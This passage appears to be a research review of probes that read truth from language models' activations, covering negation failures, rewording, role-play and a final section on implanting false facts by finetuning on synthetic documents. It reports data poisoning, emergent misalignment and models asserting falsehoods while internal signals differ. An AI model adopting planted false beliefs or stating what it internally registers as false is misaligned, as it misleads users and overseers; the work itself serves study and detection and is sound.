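Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that more varied training sentences would probably help, but they doubt that this can solve the problem completely. Researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, and these tend to be widely accepted and easy to look up as well as true. A probe could therefore learn "true and commonly believed" and score as well as one that learned "true". The two properties differ on contested claims, which researchers can't label with confidence.

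### Training a probe on coherence instead of labels

Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) builds the negation check into the training. It takes pairs made up of a statement x and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe p to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

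loss = (p(x) − (1 − p(not x)))² + min(p(x), p(not x))²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain answers. Without it, a probe could minimise the loss by always outputting 0.5. For p(x) = 0.9 and p(not x) = 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

| p(x) | p(not x) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
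| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the method does not determine which end of its scale means "true". The loss's second term also pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 or 1, however uncertain the model is. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, these outputs can at best show what a model believes, not how strongly.

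Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, slightly better than the models' own answers. Accuracy was lower, at 62.1%, for GPT-J, the only purely left-to-right model they tested. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations, the probes had very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. (The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because researchers can flip a probe that is usually wrong.) At layer 56, the loss was 0.003 and the accuracy 56.8%. The probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. It had learned to detect "not", which is enough to produce a low loss on every pair.

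Burns and colleagues had anticipated this shortcut. They subtract the average activations of the affirmative sentences from the activations of each one, do the same for the negated sentences, and rescale both groups. This removes the average difference between the groups, so a linear probe should not be able to use it. Levinstein and Herrmann applied the same correction, but the probes they report had a hidden layer and could exploit subtler differences. They accept that a better correction may exist.

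Their main objection is about logic, and no such correction would answer it. For any proposition A, the probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1. If A is "x is true and commonly believed", then not-A is "x is false or not commonly believed". A probe that assigned the probability of A to x and the probability of not-A to the negation of x would satisfy the first term exactly.

Farquhar and colleagues generalized the objection in 2023. A probe can use any yes-or-no property of the underlying claim, such as whether it is about Europe, and output 1 for x and 0 for not-x when the claim has the property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. This probe has zero loss on every pair, although it doesn't measure truth. Whether training finds such a probe depends on which properties are easy to read from the activations. CCS will find truth only if truth is easier to read than every other property whose value flips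 when a sentence is negated. Kassner and colleagues treated coherence under negation as a requirement for belief. It may well be one, but many properties other than truth are also coherent under negation.

### One truth direction, then two

Training on labelled data remained more common, and much of the later work used linear probes instead of more powerful classifiers. Marks and Tegmark (2024) used one of the simplest methods, taking the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false statements as the truth direction. They chose which activations to examine by first finding those that affected the model's output. According to Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Marks and Tegmark's directions worked across topics and sentence structures.

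A single direction still left the failure on negated sentences unexplained. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), argued that truth occupies two directions. In their account, the activations a for a statement are approximately

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false statements in the same way for both polarities, while the separation along the polarity-dependent direction t_P reverses for negated statements.

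For affirmative statements, p = 1, so true and false statements separate along t_G + t_P, while for negated statements the direction is t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum and cannot separate t_G from t_P.

Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. The table places four statements in the plane they span. The affirmative probe's score is the first coordinate plus twice the second.

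| Statement | True? | Position along t_G, t_P | Score from affirmative probe | Score along t_G alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | −1, −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | 1, −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1, 2 | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe ranks the two affirmative statements correctly and the two negated ones backwards, whereas t_G ranks all four correctly. If t_G were the longer of the two vectors, the affirmative probe would also rank the negated statements correctly.

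The second coordinate is positive for both statements about France and negative for both about Japan. So t_P marks whether the claim in a sentence is correct once any "not" is removed, rather than whether the sentence contains "not".

Vicidomini found the same pattern in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it almost completely reversed the ranking. The general direction, calculated by adding the affirmative and negated truth directions, scored 0.954 on negated statements. Vicidomini also mixed affirmative and negated statements and extracted the direction of greatest difference between paired sentences, without labelling which were negated. The result almost matched t_P, the polarity-sensitive direction. In that model, the claim inside the sentence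 affected the activations more than the truth of the whole sentence did.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from this account. The classifier fits one direction to the truth labels and another to the polarity labels, projects each statement's activations onto both, and classifies the statement from the two resulting numbers. Bürger and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.8% (± 1.5 points) in 52 realistic scenarios where a model had produced lies.

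This success answers only part of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection. The classifier needs negated sentences in its training data, and Levinstein and Herrmann had already expected more of these to produce a better probe. A direction that works on negated sentences could still fail on some other kind of sentence. The scenarios with lies are better evidence because they are very unlike the training statements.

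How much of the truth signal a single direction captures also depends on the material. Vicidomini compared a single direction with a linear classifier that could use all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at one layer.

| Statements | Single direction, AUROC | Full linear classifier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
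| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The single direction was nearly as good as the full classifier on well-known facts, but much worse on the mixed set. Different kinds of fact seem to have somewhat different truth directions, so a single direction can't fit them all exactly. The middle row also shows that a model's activations can distinguish true statements from false ones for more facts than the model can state. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly, although this strict test probably understates its knowledge.

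### From early layers to middle layers

Bürger and colleagues based their account on a single layer. Poulis and colleagues tested all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 1,594 affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and 1,594 negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the affirmative sentences and tested it on both sets.

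From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false sentences higher than true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked the negated sentences correctly.

The balance between the two directions changes over the same layers. Poulis and colleagues calculated that at layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each explains about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share is falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how models represent truth.

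The early signal contains more information than sentence polarity, the surface feature they describe. Every sentence in the negated set contains "not", so a probe that detected only "not" would score about 0.5. To score near 0, the probe must reliably separate "Paris is not in France" from "Paris is not in Australia". By layer 4, the network evidently encodes the association between Paris and France, but at the end of the sentence it has not yet combined this association with "not".

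t_G overtakes t_P at around layer 14, which is about where Zhou and colleagues found that the combined meaning reaches the end of the prompt in the base version of the same model. The match is only suggestive, because the sentences and the model versions differ.

It is unclear whether the early signal counts as knowledge. It could reflect a stored fact or an association between words such as "Paris" and "France", which Petroni and colleagues worried about when they tested BERT. Both would produce the same score on affirmative sentences. Singh and colleagues found that RoBERTa's apparent truth signal did not reverse under negation, which would fit a network that never develops more than this early signal.

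### Weak models or badly chosen layers?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the probes' failure on negated statements to the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, across six topics and a range of Llama models. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

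| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, simple and complex probes performed about equally well. Bao and colleagues infer that a better probe won't find a consistent truth direction in a model that lacks one.

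However, they read each model at only one layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found t_P and t_G evenly balanced. The partial success with this model may therefore reflect the choice of layer as much as the model's ability. A larger model might have scored better because its chosen layer came at a later stage of processing.

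The choice of layer does not obviously explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, though. They used layers 52, 56 and 60 of the 60-layer LLaMA 30b, far beyond the point where Llama 3.1 8B had combined the fact with "not". Either LLaMA 30b never formed a strong general direction, as Bao and colleagues would expect of a weaker model, or the signal had faded by the last layers, or the more flexible classifiers learned to use some other feature. Running linear probes on all of LLaMA 30b's layers would help distinguish these explanations.

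### Counting and arithmetic

A negated sentence takes only slightly more work to check than a simple fact. Poulis and colleagues also tested sentences that take more steps to check, using only facts about cities that the model knows.

A probe trained on layer 25 activations for single facts worked well on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". It also worked on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check without counting by confirming that both cities are in France. It failed on lists of five or six cities. A probe trained on the two-city sentences scored 0.57 on five-city ones, and even a probe trained on five-city sentences scored only 0.82. Most of the drop occurred when the list grew from two cities to three.

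The probes were similarly limited on arithmetic. Truth became readable in later layers than it did for factual statements, and only equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated clearly into true and false. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. But a probe trained on one-operation equations separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Equations and statements about cities share little vocabulary, so this result is some of the best evidence in the study for a general signal of correctness.

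Poulis and colleagues conclude that difficulty limits truth directions. They argue that the model can represent the truth of five-city sentences, since a probe trained on them does fairly well, with a score of 0.82. Other probes must then fail for another reason. That inference is shaky, because a rough estimate of the count might be enough for that score. They did not record the model's own answers, so they can't say whether it could count the cities. If a model cannot work out "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without writing down steps, a probe can't find the answer in its activations at the full stop. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the harder sentences are also longer, which could confound the result.

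*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues, against earlier work, that a probe's failure to transfer also does not show that no general truth direction exists. A probe trained on one kind of sentence may learn a direction specific to that kind even when the same activations contain a more general one, as the affirmative probes in the two-direction account do. The hypothesis is that models contain truth directions at many levels of generality, from one that works in all domains to ones that work in a single domain.

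### What a successful probe proves

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to identify probes that succeed only because they are powerful classifiers. Researchers train the same probe on the same activations but with random labels, which it can fit only by memorising examples. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its success is weak evidence about the model.

Azaria and Mitchell ran a simple check for memorisation by training their classifier on shuffled labels as well as real ones. It fitted 86.4% of its training examples with the real labels and 62.5% with the shuffled ones. The classifier could therefore memorise a little, but much of its success with the real labels must have come from a pattern in the activations.

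Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within pairs 200 times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layer. The average AUROC was 0.588, above the chance level of 0.5, because choosing the best of 29 layers raises the score even when the labels are random. The real labels gave 0.938, higher than any of the random runs.

Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained probes on its activations for statements about animals, keeping the original labels. AUROC fell from 1.0 with the trained weights to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes could not extract truth from the sentences alone, so the signal must come from the model's training.

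These controls show that the signal is in the activations, but not that it represents truth or that the model uses it. A signal for "true and commonly believed" would pass all of them. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast well by reversing every tip, but the nephew's forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe is like the nephew because it is trained to turn whatever the model contains into right answers.

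To show that a model uses a direction, researchers must intervene on its activations. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, using models that first answered a question and then judged whether the answer was correct. They fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers and added it to the activations at an intermediate layer. With "yes" and "no" as the options, each unit added raised the logit for "correct" by 2.39 relative to "incorrect", and the effect was positive in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Adding random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect.

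The same study separates a model's judgement of an answer from the way the model has to express that judgement. The researchers asked either "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" about the same answer, so a stable judgement should not change. A probe fitted under the ordinary question separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.815, but this fell to 0.650 under the negated question.

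They then recorded how the activations for the same input changed from one instruction to another, and found that most of the change lay along a few directions, typically about eight. If the columns of a matrix E are these directions and w is the probe's direction, the corrected probe is

w′ = w − E Eᵀ w

This removes any part of the probe that responds to how the model has to reply. Finding E requires no labels, although fitting w does. The table shows how the corrected probe performs on negated questions, with two further tasks: judging whether one statement follows from another and judging whether a response is safe.

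| Judgement | Original probe, negated question | Corrected probe, negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Does the statement follow? | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Is the response safe? | 0.480 | 0.891 |

When the researchers estimated E for each task, they left out that task's negated question but included negated questions from other tasks. The correction therefore carries over from one subject to another, but it was estimated from data that included negation.

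When a model's answer to the negated question contradicted its answer to the ordinary question, the corrected probe usually matched the answer to the ordinary question. This supports the view that many failures with "not" occur as the model turns a judgement into a reply. It is also a reason to distrust a probe that fails on negation, since the model's judgement may be intact and the probe may be picking up part of the reply.

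However, the intervention used the original direction rather than the corrected one. It shows that models respond to a direction that mixes the judgement with its expression, but not how much of that response is due to the judgement alone.

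## Whether the internal truth signal survives rewording, context and role-play

A probe can fail on reworded sentences because it learned the wrong feature, or because the model's activations no longer separate true statements from false ones. To tell these apart, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on each kind of altered statement. They reason that if a probe trained on sentences full of typos can't tell true from false in other sentences full of typos, the weakness is in the model's representation.

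### Typos, inverted word order and translation

Haller and colleagues used software to alter statements in five ways: adding one to five random typos, inserting stray punctuation (every 25 characters in the mildest version and every 5 in the harshest), negating the statements, translating them into French and Spanish, or inverting the word order like Yoda in Star Wars. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's True-False set and from three benchmarks of questions paired with right or wrong answers: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), OpenBookQA (science) and TruthfulQA. They tested ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used linear and non-linear probes and also recorded P(True), the probability the model itself gives to "correct" when asked to judge a statement after six worked examples.

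To put such different changes on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

If each token in a four-token sentence has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If a typo lowers one of those probabilities to 1/1000, the perplexity rises to about 32. Haller and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign that a text is unlike the training data. They checked this with OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that altered statements with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer word sequences (a correlation of −0.69).

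For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and their scores fell as perplexity rose. The researchers fitted a line to each decline, and the table gives the slope for the non-linear probe. A slope of zero means that unfamiliar wording made no difference.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
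| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B (base) | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

The decline was steepest on MMLU for most of the models, though not for the older OLMo. It was about as steep on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly as on the full set. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing, and that this probably helps explain why benchmark scores change with the wording of the questions.

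### Is the knowledge brittle, or only the reading of it?

Some of the alterations changed a statement's meaning. A random change to one character can make "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false while it is still labeled "true", and a mistranslation can do the same. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the decline, but not the part due to stray punctuation, which leaves every letter in place.

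Haller and colleagues also did not compare the models with people. Someone reading a sentence with a stray symbol every five characters would probably make more mistakes too, but we wouldn't conclude that their knowledge of chemistry was shallow. The researchers acknowledge that such noise is unnatural, but they used it to make the text unfamiliar because it is hard to automatically generate natural paraphrases that are both faithful and unusual.

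The researchers' own results for Llama 3.1 70B are the most direct evidence against their conclusion. On True-False, the slope was −1.53 for the non-linear probe but only −0.37 for P(True), and P(True) also declined less on the other three datasets. If the altered wording had destroyed the model's information about truth, P(True), which reflects the model's own judgement, should have declined at least as much as the probe's results. More likely, some of the information survived where the probe could not detect it. The researchers chose the best layer for each probe using the original statements and kept that layer for the altered ones, so they would have missed a signal that formed later in the network when the text was harder to read.

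The slopes are also a poor guide to which model is most robust. If two models lose the same amount of AUROC, the one whose perplexity rises less gets the steeper slope, which may partly explain the 70B model's figures. A flat slope may mean only that the probe started near chance and had little AUROC to lose. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason. The linear probe's slope for Gemma 3 4B was 0.00 on all four datasets, which could mean that the probe was perfectly robust or that it never worked.

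Translation and negation do not fit the link with familiarity. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUROC sharply. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the activation probes' AUROC, though it did lower P(True). Haller and colleagues infer that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated sentences came from the probes rather than the models. But a new probe trained only on negated sentences could succeed by reversing a signal that ignores the "not", so its success does not show that the model accounts for the negation.

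Milder rewording gives conflicting results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on original answers still scored 0.926 on unseen questions when the answers began with phrases such as "Simply put", a very light change that leaves the answer itself the same. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a direction for honesty on questions that had words substituted, were restructured, or were translated into another language and back. Its AUROC fell from above 0.999 to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model. The experiment used the original probes without retraining them, so the drop may only mean that the direction had captured the wording of the original questions.

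### When a premise should change the verdict

Unlike rewording a statement, adding a sentence before it may give a good reason to judge it differently. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tried to separate justified changes in judgment from errors. In one example, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter support the answer "December" and contradict "June".

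The table shows the average probability of truth that one linear probe, trained on examples without premises, assigned to such answers in Llama 2 7B.

| Premises | Answer they support | Answer they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stated to be correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Stated to be incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The middle row shows proper updating, since support raises the probability and contradiction lowers it. The last row is harder to judge because two policies are defensible. A model that accepts the text as true should not become more confident in "December" after reading that the premises supporting it are incorrect, so the probability should be at most 0.50. A model that relies on its own knowledge of New York should ignore the false denial and stay near 0.78. The actual figure of 0.59 lies between the two, closer to the first. In OLMo, instruction tuning moved the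 later layers further towards accepting the text as true.

Other shifts are errors under any policy. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, neither of which bears on the answer. The random characters shifted the same probe's output about as far as the real premises did (1.04 times as far), and the unrelated sentences shifted it nearly as far (0.90 times). Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the effect of the random characters. These ratios show that irrelevant text adds a lot of noise to a single reading from the probe. They ignore the direction of the shifts, so they do not show that the model treats random characters as it treats real evidence.

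The probe's error was clearer on a second dataset, about pictures the model could not see. Supporting premises raised the average probability to 0.67, but describing the same premises as incorrect raised it to 0.71. Calling premises incorrect should not increase the probability more than asserting them does.

Schouten and colleagues also changed the activations for the premises in Llama 2 13B. When they pushed true premises towards "false" along the probe's direction, the probability of the supported answers fell by up to about ten percentage points, and that of the contradicted answers rose. The network therefore uses something along this direction when it connects one sentence to the next. However, they measured the effect with the same direction, not from the text the model went on to write.

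### Conversations that reverse the signal

A conversation can reverse a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in answers to factual questions. After the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included some reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It had apparently learned which answer the situation called for. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that it could succeed only by using a signal that didn't depend on that instruction.

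The improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues pasted in finished scripts as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model appears to describe its own consciousness, and in another it moves from discussing the spiritual power of chakras to calling itself a god. The scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's topic flipped. A live conversation about consciousness had a similar effect. In a scripted debate about whether the model was conscious, the signal switched back and forth with the side the model was playing.

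Science-fiction stories on similar themes had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think role-play is a better explanation than a change in what the model knows or believes. They tested only a few conversations. Questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" also have no agreed answer, which is partly why they added the chakra script. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

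### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied role-play with characters whose beliefs are on record. They used 10 historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and 5 generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 that the character would have rejected, on matching topics. Because both sets are false, a probe that detects only truth should score them alike. If the model playing the role adopts the character's view of the world, the probe's scores for the accepted statements should shift towards "true".

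The researchers gave models their roles through a prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in context, or finetuning on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then on reflections the model writes in character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, behaves badly on many other subjects.

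They scaled the probe so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a false claim and then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Reported shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
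|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on the role | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary finetuning produced a convincing character, which judges recognised in 98.4% of answers to questions about identity, but it barely changed the probe's score for the character's false beliefs. The model usually retracted these false claims when challenged, often while staying in character. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play, like prompting and in-context examples, changes a model's output much more than what it represents as true.

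After the deeper Open Character Training, the model was also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths that the character could not have accepted. It defended its false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, but the reported shift in the probe was smaller, so behaviour and activations rank the two models differently.

The three shifts in the table were measured in different ways. The figure for Open Character Training compares accepted falsehoods with rejected ones at layer 30, while the figure for ordinary finetuning is the change in accepted falsehoods alone. With the same comparison at layer 56, the shifts were +0.20 and −0.03 respectively, a sharper contrast. The misalignment figure comes from a different set of statements, about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them. That model's defence rate covers 13 topics,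 many of them moral, such as whether torture is legitimate, and a probe trained on facts may measure something else on moral questions.

Sturgeon and colleagues name a more general confound, that the probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model treats it as true. Their figures make this a serious possibility. The accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 after ordinary finetuning, which had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before the model played any role. That is well above ordinary falsehoods, as one would expect if the probe partly responds to claims made in many old texts.

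Their controls are also less clean than the main text suggests. In-context biographies lowered the scores of most statements, but accepted falsehoods fell less than rejected ones. On Llama, this difference was 0.88 with the right character's biography, 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives and about 0.35 with encyclopedia facts. Much of the effect that seemed to track the character's beliefs therefore came from something other than the character. On Qwen 3 8B, only the right biography produced a positive difference. The Llama figures match those reported for layer 30, where the probe, trained on plain text, fell to chance on chat-formatted text.

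These results seem to conflict with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. The two teams read the activations in different places. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own "Yes" or "No", given in its role, while Sturgeon and colleagues used a statement in the user's turn, where the character is not speaking. This difference may not fully explain the conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues report little change when they put the statements in the model's turn. The topics also differ. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals for answers about the conversation's own subject but not for general science, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues tested the historical roles on hundreds of claims that the prompt never mentioned.

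### When activations and answers disagree

An early explanation for such gaps was that models "know" the truth but say something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now very old, by comparing linear probes with the models' direct answers on three sets of questions. The probes were always more accurate, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, it was 0.7 percentage points on general yes-or-no questions and 20.6 points on a set of factual claims.

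The best evidence for hidden knowledge would be cases where the probe is confident and right while the model's answer is confident and wrong. Such cases were common only on the factual claims, where the probe also often made confident errors. Most disagreements arose because either the probe or the answer was uncertain, and the probe's confidence predicted its accuracy better than the model's confidence in its answers predicted theirs. Each also did well on questions where the other did badly, so averaging the two gave higher accuracy than the probe alone in four of six tests. Some of the probe's advantage came from its training. When Liu and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 XL on questions with correct answers, the model's answers were more accurate than the probe on two of the three question sets.

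Newer models show a clearer gap. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three models, such as who wrote a book or married a given person, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. It measured knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Scores from a linear probe showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The output-based scores also ranked given answers, so the gap is not simply due to recognition being easier than recall. But the probe was trained on labelled examples and the output-based scores were not, which may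 explain part of the gap.

A probe and a model's own answers can also disagree about whether a text contradicts itself. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human readers. The two versions of a story are almost identical, but in one a later sentence conflicts with what came before, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. The researchers trained a linear probe to tell the versions apart, either at the end of the conflicting sentence or at the end of the story, and also asked the models to judge each story's coherence.

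| Model | Probe, conflicting sentence | Probe, end of story | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

On a seven-point scale, Qwen2.5 7B rated the coherent stories 6.63 on average and the incoherent ones 6.61. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Qwen3 8B sometimes flagged harmless details as problems, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

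De Langis and colleagues describe a gap between what the models encode internally and what they output, but much of it depends on where in the text the probe is applied. The models gave their judgements after the story had ended, and by then the probe was much less accurate. At that point, the probes and the models' judgements were fairly close in accuracy, and two of the five models in the table did better than their probes. The earlier information may have faded, or it may remain at the conflicting sentence, where attention could still retrieve it.

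The probe may also have detected surprise instead of contradiction. All the models gave the conflicting sentence a lower probability than the same sentence in the coherent version, and de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate surprise from contradiction with these stories. Surprising events often make a story good, so a model can register surprise without detecting a contradiction.

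We therefore can't safely assume that a probe shows what the model really believes and that the model's answer distorts it. The answer is sometimes more accurate than the probe, and a probe can extract information that has no effect on what the model says. Trusting only the answers would also be a mistake, because it would mean attributing Darwin's beliefs to a model that was role-playing him.

The question "What does the model believe?" may also have more than one answer for the same set of weights. In a debate about Gemma 3 27B's consciousness, the model's truth signal switched between opposite answers with no change to the weights. Its signal for basic science stayed roughly the same, so it may be reasonable to speak of what the model believes about those questions. On its consciousness, the evidence supports at most a claim about the model in a particular role at a particular point in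 the conversation.

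## Training models on documents that say a claim is false

Researchers rarely know which texts gave a model the beliefs they test. They can avoid this problem by writing the texts themselves, training a model on them and then testing its beliefs. If the texts deny a claim, the experiment also shows whether the model stores the denial along with the claim.

### Belief depth and its three tests

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They wanted to measure "belief depth", meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining.

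The generality test checks whether the model uses the implanted fact when nobody mentions it. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked for code to run a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text based on the fact, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The third test uses truth classifiers to check whether the model's activations for the implanted fact resemble those for true statements.

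The false claims varied in plausibility. The most plausible were false reports of events from shortly before or after the end of the model's training data. "Subtle" claims sounded reasonable but conflicted with expert knowledge, such as the claim, used by Slocum and colleagues, that children dream in black and white. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

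The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. For prompting, they wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best one. Model editing directly changes selected weights that link a subject to an object. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact is true, and the target model is trained on them. They used 40,000 such documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

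| Method | Generality | Robustness | Ordinary truth classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly passed | Failed | Mostly passed | Failed |
| Model editing | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly passed | Mostly passed | Mostly passed | Passed only for the most plausible facts |

Outside the last column, synthetic documents failed mostly on egregiously false claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. By the standard of coherence, these answers conflict, and neither alone shows what the model believes.

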